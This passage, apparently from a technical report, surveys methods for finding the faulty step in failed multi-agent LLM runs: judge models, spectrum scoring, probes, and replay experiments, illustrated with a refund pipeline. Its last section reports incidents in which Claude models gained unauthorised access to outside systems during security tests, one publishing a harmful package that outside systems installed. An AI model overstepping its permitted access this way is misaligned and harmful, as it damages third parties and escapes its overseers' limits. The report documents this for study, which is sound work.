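Zheng and colleagues don't state how many transcripts they tested. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of transcripts out of 63 or 28, about half of each subset, so they probably tested on those halves and used the rest to train the probes described below. In that case, the best step results are 33 out of 63 and 11 out of 28, and Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on the long transcripts by one transcript. A true accuracy anywhere between about 24 and 58 percent could plausibly produce 11 hits out of 28, so the table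 can't be used to rank the models, but it does show that they are well above the 2025 level.

Another recent model scored lower. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on nearly all of Who&When. Reading one step at a time, the model found the labelled step in 32 percent of the short transcripts and 19 percent of the long ones. The two studies used different models, prompts and transcripts, so it is hard to say what caused the gap.

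Changing the prompt alone can make a large difference, as numbering the steps and including the annotators' guidelines did for GPT-4o in DoVer. Xu and Gao found a smaller effect on the text-game runs. When they asked only for the faulty step, GPT-4.1 got it right in 58.8 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2 percent. The scores fell to 50.8 and 51.4 percent with the benchmark's own prompt, which also requires the agent, one of 17 types of error and a one-line reason. It is probably better to ask for the step alone and classify the error later.

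A prompt can also improve agent accuracy without improving step accuracy. Zheng and colleagues tried a two-stage prompt in which the model names the agent first and then the step. On the short transcripts, this raised the agent accuracy of Gemma 4B, a small open model, to 60 percent, from 30 percent when it read everything at once, but its step accuracy stayed at 11 percent.

### Comparing many runs

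A judge that reads one failed run has nothing to compare it with. Programmers have long used a method called spectrum analysis to make that comparison for ordinary software. They run a program many times and look for parts that are active in failed runs and inactive in successful ones. A common formula for how suspicious a part is, known as Ochiai, is

*s* = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))

where *f* is the number of failed runs in which the part was active, *p* is the number of successful runs in which it was active, and *F* is the number of all failed runs.

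Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to agents in *Spectrum-Based Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*. Their tool, FAMAS, re-runs the failed task repeatedly and scores each action. It first has to match equivalent actions across runs, because agents phrase the same action differently each time. Their own scoring formula also accounts for the patterns in which agents become active and actions occur.

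The refund weekend shows what the basic formula can do. With the frequencies supposed earlier, the scores are:

| Behaviour | Failed runs | Successful runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator returns the full price | 36 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Summary lacks the 30-day limit | 36 | 12 | 0.87 |
| Checker looks only at the arithmetic | 36 | 84 | 0.55 |

The incomplete summary gets a high score, even though a judge might find nothing wrong with the sentence. But the calculator ranks first because its behaviour most closely matches the outcome, and the checker ranks last because it behaved the same way in every run. Spectrum analysis can only find causes that vary between runs, so more re-runs would not move the checker up the list.

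The method also takes a lot of compute, since each re-run repeats the whole pipeline. That hardly matters for a refund, but it would for a run of 200 steps. The re-runs must not have real effects, so the shop would need a simulated payment tool.

### Checking steps against written rules

Another way to help the judge is to tell it what a correct run looks like. AgentRx, a tool from Microsoft, does this with explicit constraints derived from material such as tool definitions and written policies. It checks the constraints at each step and logs every violation with the supporting evidence. A language model then uses this log to choose the decisive step. According to *CatchBench* (2026), the work on AgentRx comes with 170 hand-annotated failed traces. Qi and colleagues divide failure attribution methods into constraint-guided, data-driven and causal families.

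For the refunds, a constraint that a return after day 30 earns at most half the price would flag the calculator's 200 euros. Flagging the policy agent two steps earlier would take a second constraint, that a summary must keep every time limit, which is harder to think of before the overpayments than after them.

The log is valuable even when the judge picks the wrong step, because an engineer can check each violation in seconds. A bare verdict that step 14 "seems to have misled the team" is much harder to check. But the log misses errors that break no written rule, such as many poor choices of search strategy.

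### Telling the judge how the agents communicate

In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the judge a description of the pipeline's layout. They distinguish four layouts: layered systems pass work forward along a chain, centralised ones have a hub, decentralised ones consist of equal peers, and in a shared message pool every agent reads from a common board. Their tool, MAScope, identifies MAST failure modes but does not try to find the faulty step, so it can only narrow the search.

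MAScope first works out the layout of the agents, because many logs don't record it. It condenses the transcript to about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) and replaces the agents' names with neutral labels. A language model then proposes up to 24 relations between agents, such as control, use or feedback, and must cite a passage for each one. A program discards relations that the cited passage doesn't support, and a final stage assigns the layout. A team needs to do this only once per pipeline.

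The judge then reads each failed run along with its layout, a short description of that layout's typical failures, and the share of earlier runs with that layout in which each failure mode occurred. Layered systems tended to lose information as it passed between layers, while centralised systems tended to fail at verification. The refund pipeline is centralised and its checker failed at verification, but the pipeline also lost information, which was more typical of layered systems.

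Liu and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a judge's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it found. Macro-F1 averages this over the 14 failure modes, so rare modes count as much as common ones. On 851 traces, giving a small, cheap model the true layout raised its score from 0.173 to 0.350. Doing the same for a larger model, GPT-5.4, raised its score from 0.372 to 0.399. When MAScope had to infer the layout, the small model still scored 0.346, at an estimated 6 percent of the cost of having the larger model read 1,000 runs.

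The doubling probably overstates the value of the layout. Each of the three frameworks in those 851 traces uses only one layout, so the frequencies also describe which labels to expect from ChatDev, MetaGPT or Magentic-One. On another set of traces, with deliberately inserted faults and a wider mix of frameworks and layouts, the small model gained only 0.017 and GPT-5.4 gained 0.036. Even at the best score of about 0.4, the judge gets many labels wrong.

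### What small models encode but don't state

Zheng and colleagues asked whether judges fail because they lack the necessary information or because they don't use it. They tested this on seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Zheng and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of every step and trained a linear probe on it. A probe of this kind is a weighted sum

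*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the hidden state after scaling, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that labelled faulty steps score high and all other steps score low. On a new transcript, the step with the highest score is the prediction. The model itself stays unchanged and doesn't have to answer anything.

| Step accuracy across the seven models | Short transcripts | Long transcripts |
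|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

The probe beat the best prompt for every model on both sets of transcripts. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, but their evidence doesn't fully support that name. The probe learned from labelled failures in the same benchmark, whereas the prompted models saw none, so the probe may have learned only how errors in Who&When are usually worded or where they usually occur. The paper doesn't compare the probe with an equally simple classifier that sees only the words. It also doesn't explain how the probe was chosen from the two available for each layer of a model. With 28 test transcripts, choosing the best probe after seeing the test results could raise the reported score by several points.

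Grafting tests more directly whether a model has information about the faulty step that has too little influence on its answer. Zheng and colleagues looked for attention heads (small components that determine which earlier text a model draws on) that tend to focus on the faulty step just before the model answers. They chose a step by majority vote across up to five of these heads, then added a signal for that step to other heads that influence the answer. For all seven models, this identified the faulty step more accurately than the best prompt did. The result makes it more believable that the information was there but underused, although the researchers again needed labelled runs to find the right heads.

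Large closed models name the right step about as often as probes find it in small models. Only their developers can run the same experiment on them, so it remains unknown whether probes would find the right step more often than these models name it.

### Judges trained for the job

Labelled failures can also be used to train a judge, but this takes many of them and people label slowly, so researchers generate the labels. *AgenTracer* (2026) replays failed runs with a corrected step to see which correction makes them succeed, and uses a program to insert errors into runs. It then uses the resulting data to train AgenTracer-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning. The paper's abstract reports a lead of up to 18.18 percent on Who&When over models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025. Jin and colleagues could not re-test AgenTracer-8B because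 its developers haven't released it.

ReCast, the method of Jin and colleagues, works more like a probe. An open model with 27 billion parameters reads the transcript, and ReCast takes its hidden states for each step from a selection of layers. A small network receives these states both in their original form and relative to the average over successful runs, then processes all steps together and ranks them. For the tests on Who&When, this network was trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs from outside the benchmark. The tests support Zheng and colleagues' view that hidden states contain useful information about errors, because here the training and test runs come from different collections.

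The table compares step accuracy in the ReCast experiments. CHIEF is an untrained method in which a language model turns the transcript into a graph of causes and works backward through it. The last column covers text runs from Who&When Pro, the benchmark of inserted errors mentioned in the previous section.

| Method | Who&When, short | Who&When, long | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first step | 16% | 2% | 7% |
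| Random step | 16% | 6% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole transcript | 27% | 18% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 32% | 19% | 64% |
| AgenTracer-8B, as its developers reported | 37% | 21% | – |
| CHIEF | 40% | 24% | – |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | 91% |

ReCast clearly beats the other methods in the table, but GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 52 and 39 percent in Zheng and colleagues' test without special training. That test used different transcripts, so ReCast may still be as good, but a team with access to a leading model has little reason so far to train its own tracer. Lower computing costs might be one reason, since ReCast is fast once the hidden states are available.

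### Who&When Pro and inserted errors

ReCast's 91 percent on *Who&When Pro* is the most striking number in that table. To build the dataset, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, injected an error there and let the run continue. According to Xu and Gao, the text version injects the error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt. The 12,326 failures come from 26 existing benchmarks and cover text, images and video.

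The method establishes where the inserted error is, but it is less certain that the error caused every failure. Agents that continue from a sound step can also fail by chance, and their one success in the original run does not rule this out.

Most of the text runs also have little to do with agent pipelines. Xu and Gao counted 6,257, of which only 1,750 come from multi-agent systems. The rest come from single agents, where naming the responsible agent is trivial. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses the same number, 1,750, for its own test.

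GPT-5.6 Luna did almost twice as well on Who&When Pro when it read one step at a time, but this made little difference on Who&When. This may be because everything before the inserted error in a Who&When Pro run comes from a successful run, so false alarms are less likely and the first suspicious step is usually the faulty one. In a natural failure, the agents have often made several harmless mistakes before the decisive one.

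The score of 64 percent is also less impressive than it looks. Xu and Gao tried a rule that always picks the last or second-to-last step, depending on the system, without using the transcript's content. It was right in 51.4 percent of all text runs.

Xu and Gao then tested how easily the inserted errors can be recognised from their wording. A simple classifier scored each step by its words alone, without seeing the task or any other step. It found the inserted error in all 311 text-game runs and in 95 percent of 3,276 runs by another system, smolagents. Some of the text is very odd. In one run, the agent's reasoning at the faulty step was "Repetitive loop: repeating 'go to drawer 1' 3 times", which an agent stuck in a loop would be unlikely to write. Other inserted errors read more naturally. Xu and Gao point out that the classifier may partly be detecting mistakes that any careful reader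 could see in the step itself.

The text-game runs have another flaw. In 310 of the 311, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the inserted error, so the faulty step is nearly always the last one with any reasoning. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 did not use this shortcut, but models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels did, and even one with 1.5 billion parameters scored almost 100 percent. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while those of models not trained on the labels fell by at most 9.

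The refund shop needs to know whether such a judge would work on natural failures. AFTraj, a benchmark with both kinds of failure, gives some indication. The methods it tested had to raise an alarm at the right step while reading the run from the beginning.

| Method | 108 inserted errors | 55 natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one step at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 30.9% |
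| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The two trained methods lose more than half of their accuracy on natural failures, while GPT-4.1 does slightly better on them. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, because all the failed programming runs in AFTraj have inserted errors and most of the natural failures come from other work. Among the 68 failures on general agent tasks, the trained methods' gap shrinks from about 46 points to between 8 and 13, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

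Xu and Gao therefore used a larger set of 468 failures from those tasks to compare the word classifier with one that uses only a step's position, length and format. The word classifier did better on inserted errors (64 against 45 percent) but not on natural ones (58 against 63 percent). This is fairly good evidence that inserted errors carry recognisable wording that natural errors lack, at least in this benchmark.

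ReCast's results fit the same pattern. It scored 91 percent on Who&When Pro after training on other runs from that benchmark, but 45 and 33 percent on the natural failures in Who&When. Nobody has tested whether it relies on wording as the simple classifier does, and the natural failures may just be harder.

Larger collections of natural failures are starting to appear. *LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 failed runs without inserted errors, on long tasks such as repairing software, and some of its labelled errors lie more than 50 steps into the run. But someone has to decide which step was decisive in a natural failure, so the labels are again uncertain. Until better benchmarks exist, the shop would learn more from testing a judge on 20 or 30 of its own failures whose causes it has confirmed than from any published score.

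## Testing a suspected cause by re-running the system

To find out whether the missing 30-day limit caused the overpayments, the shop can restore the limit, rerun the orders and count how many still go wrong. It also has to rerun the orders without the change, because a late return can be handled correctly or incorrectly by chance.

### Restoring a run and changing one thing

An engineer restores the failed run to its state just before the suspected step, makes one change, such as replacing a message, and lets the agents finish the run without further changes. The engineer repeats this several times, then does the same number of runs from the same state without the change. The difference between the two failure rates is the effect of the change.

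Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this procedure to test how well 13 models diagnose failures. The failures came from agents doing back-office work, such as refunds and product recalls, in a simulated online shop. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues five times after the replacement and, as the control, five times after its own action. The score is

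causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The measured effect of changing a step depends heavily on the control, in which the agent's original action is repeated and the run continues. When Canale and Soulis repeated the original action at randomly chosen steps, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded, even though they had selected the 62 failures for being hard to recover from. The chance of recovery also varies by step. In one run, the unchanged agent succeeded in none of five continuations from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43. One model proposed a different refund at step 42, and all five continuations then failed, which gave the proposal a score of −60 points against the control from that step. Against the control from step 34, it would have scored zero and looked harmless, because none of those continuations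 succeeded either.

The models scored between 32 and 51 points, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When one model diagnosed all the failures a second time, it chose the same step in only 74 percent of them. Engineers should therefore treat the step a model chooses as one of several possible causes.

The shop also has to decide how much its control should hold fixed. If each run continues from the recorded summary, which omits the limit, about 75 percent of runs will overpay, based on the hypothetical 36 of 48 orders above. Comparing these runs with runs that continue from a corrected summary shows whether the omission mattered in this order. If the policy agent instead writes a new summary for each run, about 30 percent will overpay. The second control is better for testing a lasting repair, because the shop wants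 to know how much the repair would lower its overall rate of overpayment.

### DoVer's four stages

DoVer, short for "do, then verify", automates this kind of test for multi-agent systems. Ma and colleagues divide the work into four stages:

1. **Split the run into attempts.** A language model finds the points at which the orchestrator made a new plan.
2. **Propose a cause.** For each attempt, the model names a suspected agent and step and gives a reason.
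3. **Write an intervention.** The model rewrites either the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent.
4. **Re-run.** The software restores the state it saved at that step, inserts the new text and lets the agents continue, three times per intervention.

The three re-runs lead to one of four verdicts. A language model measures each run's progress by counting how many milestones the run reached, out of up to five taken from a human solution.

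| Verdict on the proposed cause | Result of the three re-runs |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | At least two succeed |
| Partly confirmed | Fewer than two succeed, but at least two carry out the intervention and get clearly further, by about one milestone |
| Refuted | Fewer than two succeed, and at least two carry out the intervention without getting clearly further |
| Inconclusive | Anything else, usually because the agents did not carry out the intervention |

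Ma and colleagues tested DoVer on two frameworks, with GPT-4o running the agents and proposing the repairs.

| Tasks | Interventions | Successful re-runs | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One: AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Magentic-One: GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Magentic-One: GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
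| AG2: maths problems | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

DoVer repaired 18 to 28 percent of failed attempts in Magentic-One and 49 percent in AG2, and it confirmed or refuted roughly 30 to 60 percent of the proposed causes. The share of Magentic-One tasks it repaired at least once may be higher, because each task had between 2.5 and 4 attempts on average, each with its own intervention. On the maths problems, DoVer intervened in only 141 of the 214 failed tasks.

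The main weakness is that Ma and colleagues compared each re-run with the original failure, not with re-runs from the same step without the edit. If the agents had a 30 percent chance of recovering on their own, a useless edit would succeed in at least two of three re-runs 22 percent of the time, and DoVer would count the cause as confirmed. This matters most for the maths problems. The system had solved 91 percent of all 2,400 problems on its first try, so many of the failures may have been chance errors that a second try would have fixed.

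They tested two other ways of using feedback on the 26 failed GAIA tasks in the second row. In one, the model criticised and revised its final answer. In the other, it added its criticism as a message and the agents worked for another round. Neither method turned any of the failures into a success. This is good evidence against waiting until the end of a run to correct it, but it does not show how often the agents would have recovered if restarted partway through.

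DoVer usefully separates tests that refute a proposed cause from tests that are inconclusive. In one run, it proposed that the browsing agent had failed because it could not find a data file. The agent had in fact already opened the file. When told to open it, the agent did so and failed again, which refuted the proposal. In another run, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one page instead, so the failure of that re-run doesn't show whether the advice was right. After the researchers added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three tasks that had been inconclusive.

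The refund shop could have the same problem. If it told the checker to compare the amount with the policy but forgot to provide the policy, the overpayments would continue, and the shop might wrongly conclude that the narrow check had not mattered.

### CausalFlow's responsibility score

*CausalFlow* tests every step of a failed run except the last. A language model writes up to three small corrections of a step, and the method works out what would follow from each. The responsibility score of step *sᵢ* is

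CRS(*sᵢ*) = 1 if at least one of the corrections turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise

This method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7 percent. All the failures came from single agents working on maths, programming, web searches and medical questions, so the result does not cover handoffs between agents.

A score that needs only one success in three works well when re-running a step always gives the same result, as it usually does for a short computer program, but it works badly for the refund pipeline. The unrepaired pipeline handles 70 percent of late returns correctly, so at least one of three useless changes would be followed by a correct refund 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.3³). Nearly every step before the calculator's step would therefore appear responsible.

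Many of the 555 repairs were also not tested by actually re-running the system. For the web and medical questions, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. The researchers checked 30 of these repairs by hand for each benchmark and found that 90.9 and 86.2 percent were correct.

The model that wrote the corrections was also given the right answer, although it was instructed not to use that answer directly. When the answer was withheld, the repair rate fell by 21 points on the web questions, where the main experiment had repaired only 21.9 percent of failures. The rate fell by 6 points on the medical questions and did not fall on maths or programming. Some of the successful corrections may therefore have supplied the answer instead of fixing the reasoning. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested the policy agent's step by inserting the sentence "The refund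 is 100 euros".

### Redrawing a step

*Causal Agent Replay* offers a way to test a step without writing a correction. The software keeps everything before the step unchanged, has the same model produce the step again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and measures how often the bad outcome returns.

With the frequencies supposed earlier, redrawing the steps of one overpaid order would give these results:

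| Step redrawn | Chance of overpayment afterwards | Reduction from the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's request | 30% | 70 points |
| Policy agent's summary | 30% | 70 points |
| Calculator's amount | 75% | 25 points |
| Checker's verdict | 100% | 0 points |

Re-running the system from the orchestrator's request reduces failures as much as re-running it from the policy agent's summary, even if the wording of the request made no difference, because the policy agent also writes a new summary, which usually includes the limit. The size of the reduction therefore can't identify the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* instead selects the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which it calls the point of commitment. Here that is the calculator's step, the last one where a re-run can still produce a correct order.

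The result depends on the number of redraws. With only five, the calculator would return the wrong amount every time in 24 percent of tests (0.75⁵), and the method would then select the policy agent. Like spectrum analysis, the method would never select the checker, because the checker follows the same narrow instruction each time. To test causes like this, the shop has to change something in the run. *Causal Agent Replay* also includes operations for this, such as forcing an action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history or switching to another model.

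### Dividing the effect between two repairs

Suppose the shop builds a simulated payment tool and replays late returns under four conditions, with 50 runs each. In some runs it replaces the policy agent's summary with a complete one. In others it gives the checker the policy and the return date and tells it to compare the amount with both. The figures are again made up. The last column gives 95 percent Wilson intervals, a standard measure of a proportion's uncertainty.

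| Condition | Overpaid | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 15 of 50 | 30% | 19–44% |
| Summary repaired | 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.4–10.5% |
| Checker repaired | 2 of 50 | 4% | 1–13.5% |
| Both repaired | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0–7% |

Repairing the summary lowers the rate by 28 points, and repairing the checker lowers it by 26. These reductions add up to 54 points, more than the 30 there were to remove, because in most orders either repair alone would have prevented the same overpayment.

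The Shapley value, which averages each repair's contribution over both possible orders, divides the 30 points as follows:

Summary: ½ × [(30 − 2) + (4 − 0)] = 16 points

Checker: ½ × [(30 − 4) + (2 − 0)] = 14 points

The shares now add up to 30, but they don't show that repairing the summary adds only 4 points once the checker is repaired, or that repairing the checker adds only 2 once the summary is repaired. For a team that can make only one repair, the rates in the table are more useful than the shares.

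Fifty runs are enough to show that both repairs work, because their ranges lie well below that of the unrepaired pipeline, but too few to show which is better. With two repairs, the difference between the Shapley shares always equals the difference between the failure rates with each repair alone. Here that difference is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The shop would need roughly 1,100 runs per condition to have a good chance of distinguishing true failure rates of 2 and 4 percent. It would probably do better to choose the repair that is easier to maintain, or make both.

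The runs should also cover different orders, because fifty replays of one order would give a precise result for that order but little evidence about the others.

The evidence for the Shapley estimates in *Causal Agent Replay* so far comes only from synthetic cases. In one case, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and the correct Shapley value for each is 0.455. The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and almost zero for a third step that had no influence. This shows that the calculation works when the causes are simple and known, but not how well the method works on real agents. Tools with real side effects are outside its scope.

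Testing one repair at a time can also miss a cause. For five of the 62 failures in Canale and Soulis's experiments, no model could repair the failure with a single action, possibly because some of the five combined several independent mistakes, like the refund order with both an incomplete summary and a wrong price.

### When a successful repair misses the original fault

Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. An engineer can repair the run at step 5 by making the agent read the policy, or at step 40 by entering the right amount. Both interventions correct this refund, but the second does nothing to prevent the next wrong one. They therefore say their score measures effective intervention and not root causes.

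Other researchers draw stronger conclusions from a successful re-run. Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, replaced false claims in the runs of a science agent with verified ones and repaired 65 of 141 failures. If the agent then gives the right answer, they certify the replaced claims as the root cause. But when an edit failed, their method could try other sets of claims until one worked or it ran out of attempts, and certification doesn't require re-running the agent without the edit for comparison. The 65 successes show that these failures could be repaired, but some of the re-runs may have succeeded by chance, so the certified claims may not always be the root cause.

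*Repair or Resample?* shows how much outcomes can vary between runs with the same settings. The study repeated 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems three times each, and more than half of the repeats failed (85 of 162), even though the model's randomness was set to zero. When failed tasks were restarted from the beginning without any guidance, 6.9 percent of them succeeded within three tries.

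One of those rescues clearly did not fix the underlying fault. The agents had to work out how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023, but the web pages they retrieved did not contain the observations. In one re-run, the agents answered 30 percent and acknowledged that they were relying on general historical patterns. The automatic grader accepted the answer, although the agents still lacked the data.

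A judge model picked a suspicious step in each of 536 failed runs, and the software replayed the run from that step with advice on the problem. After one such intervention, 20.2 percent of the runs succeeded, compared with 3.7 percent for interventions at a random step and 1.3 percent for interventions at the last step. The comparison groups did not receive the advice, so the gain may come from the advice, the choice of step or both.

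The shop can check for accidental successes by reading some of the repaired runs. If the missing limit was the cause, the calculator's output should cite the limit or show that it used half the price. If the amounts are right but the calculation still assumes a full refund, something else changed the outcome.

### Whether the replay matches the original run

Even an unchanged replay may not repeat the original failure. In *Repair or Resample?*, replays that restored everything before the failed step reproduced the same failure in 80.8 percent of cases, compared with 68.0 percent for complete re-runs. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it during the replay because it had received too many requests. An engineer who had changed a prompt between the two runs could easily have blamed the prompt for the new result.

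*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live re-run, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the engineer fixes how the tools respond. Recorded responses aren't always enough for a controlled replay, because after an intervention the agent may make a tool call that wasn't in the original run. The engineer therefore needs a rule for responding to new calls.

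*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) measured how well replays match the original runs in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. Liu and Lu re-ran the recorded code of 71 failed runs and compared the printed output, databases and test results. With the original settings, 42 runs matched. When they reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 matched.

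Most of the mismatches were harmless. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed to match at first, the earliest difference was in text about a login token's expiry. At least 24 of those 25 ended with the right database and test result. The other four runs ended with different data, although their printed output and test results matched.

A replay can pass every check and still differ from the original in a way that affects later steps. Two reconstructions of a run with 20 logins matched in output, databases and test results, but one produced 20 different login tokens and the other produced the same token each time. When Liu and Lu logged out and tried to reuse the first token, it worked in one reconstruction and the app rejected it in the other. An intervention that made the agent log out would therefore have led to different results in the two reconstructions, for reasons unrelated to the suspected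 cause.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem with saved states. They used a simulated environment in which tool calls fail at random, and replaced the language model with a program that follows a fixed plan and retries failed calls. From 24 points in the middle of a run, they compared the live continuation with one restored from a saved copy of the state. The copy was identical byte for byte, and the new process started with the same random seed. The two continuations still diverged in 9 of 24 cases when 5 percent of tool calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20 percent did.

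A seed determines a fixed series of random numbers. The restored run didn't match the live run because it started the series again from the beginning, while the live run had already used some of the numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position in the series, all 24 continuations matched the live run. Rebuilding the state by replaying all the earlier steps worked too.

Comparing restored copies only with one another would not have revealed the error, because five copies of each state agreed in all 24 cases. The final grade would not have revealed it either, because the program kept retrying until it succeeded and always got the same grade.

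A replay can have different random tool failures from the original run without much effect on a comparison of failure rates, as long as those failures are equally likely in both conditions. Reusing a seed is a bigger problem. If the shop started 50 replays with the same seed, they might all have the same tool failures, and would then provide much less evidence than 50 independent runs.

Hosted models add variation that the shop can't control. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model run by an outside provider, and none of four comparable calls produced the same text, while all 34 calls did on a system they controlled. Four calls are a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed. But *Causal Agent Replay* reports that even with randomness set to zero, a hosted model's output can depend on how many other requests the server is processing.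 The shop should therefore alternate repaired and unrepaired runs, so that an unannounced model update affects both.

### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. The researcher should restore a state from which the agent can continue, change only the part of the history named in the claim, and run the same agent from there. They describe four kinds of change, shown here with refund examples:

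- **Correct an error:** add the missing limit to the summary.
- **Change the source:** tell the calculator that the same summary came from the customer, not from the policy agent.
- **Replace the history with harmless text of the same length:** test whether the calculator makes mistakes simply because it has a lot to read.
- **Insert an error:** remove the limit from a summary that had it.

The researcher should also publish a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which runs restored with an unedited history agree with the live run. Agreement must be exact to support a claim about the exact course of one run, but a claim about failure rates only requires restored and live runs to fail at similar rates, within a margin fixed in advance. Instead of testing each failure by intervention, a researcher could use a method that needs fewer resources and has proved accurate on a representative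 set of failures tested that way.

According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of DoVer, *CausalFlow* and *Causal Agent Replay* reports such an agreement rate. The two researchers have not yet applied their own standard to any failure or run the larger experiment they designed. Their replay test used a fixed program, so it can't show whether a language model would act differently after a small mismatch. There is good reason to measure agreement, but no evidence yet of how often a missing certificate has led researchers to the wrong cause.

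### Choosing which steps to replay

Replay takes a lot of compute for long runs. The failed runs in Canale and Soulis's experiments averaged 66 steps. Testing three replacements at every step, with five continuations each, would take 990 continuations per failure, not counting the controls.

*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) presents a method for predicting which events a replay would show to be important. The method turns each trace into a graph and calculates 13 features of every event, such as its position in the flow of messages and whether it involves memory. A small model trained on earlier replays then ranks the events in milliseconds, without calling a language model. On types of trace absent from its training data, the model's top five contained 93 percent of the events that replay would have ranked highest, compared with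 73 percent for a simpler scoring formula.

That is an impressive saving, but the software predicts only how much an event influenced the run, and the shop needs to know which event was wrong. In the replays used for training, the software removed one event at a time and measured how much the run changed. Removing a complete and correct policy summary would also change a refund run considerably, so a correct event can rank high. Cha and colleagues present the ranking as a guide to which events to test when replays are limited, and they still recommend active replay when resources allow it.

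The transcript judges described in the previous section can also supply a shortlist, as a judge does in DoVer. If a team can't restore its system, for instance because the provider has withdrawn the model, either kind of shortlist still gives the team a reasoned guess about the cause, and the team can test a repair on new orders.

Once the shop has found a repair, it can keep the failed order as a permanent test. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays part of a recorded run from saved responses and executes only the changed part live. For all six recorded failures in the paper, the test failed with the faulty code and passed with the repaired code, although the models' responses were simulated. The shop could test a cap on refunds without calling a model, because the cap is ordinary code. To test a new instruction for the policy agent, the shop would have to have the agent write enough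 new summaries to show whether it still occasionally omitted the limit.

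## Investigating incidents in deployed systems

On the Monday after the refund weekend, the shop's pipeline may still be overpaying customers, and it may have done so on earlier weekends too. Other companies hold part of the evidence. A researcher investigating a failed benchmark run is in a better position, because the failure harmed nobody and the researcher already has the right answer and all the logs, and can repeat the run at any time.

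The shop should first stop the payments without destroying evidence. An engineer who rewrites the checker's instructions may overwrite the only copy of the old ones, leaving the shop unable to reproduce the failure. Suspending automatic refunds at the payment tool is safer because it leaves the agents unchanged. The shop should then copy the traces, instructions, settings and model versions before anyone repairs anything. It should also ask its model provider and payment company to keep their records, which could otherwise be routinely deleted during the investigation.

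The investigator should then interview people soon, before they have all heard the same explanation. Once the finance manager knows how narrow the checker's instructions were, he or she will find it harder to recall what he or she had believed about refunds below 250 euros. After the interviews, the investigator looks for other cases with the same cause, and later checks that the corrections work on real orders.

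### Three investigations from 2026

Three published investigations show how organisations have handled these tasks. The agents involved were being tested or used internally and were not finished products, but they acted on real systems. None of the investigations traces an error from one agent to another.

In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data in a practice network. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits, and they said that there was no internet access when a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In all seven runs, a single instance of Claude worked alone. Axios' *Anthropic's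 models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives the organisational cause as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

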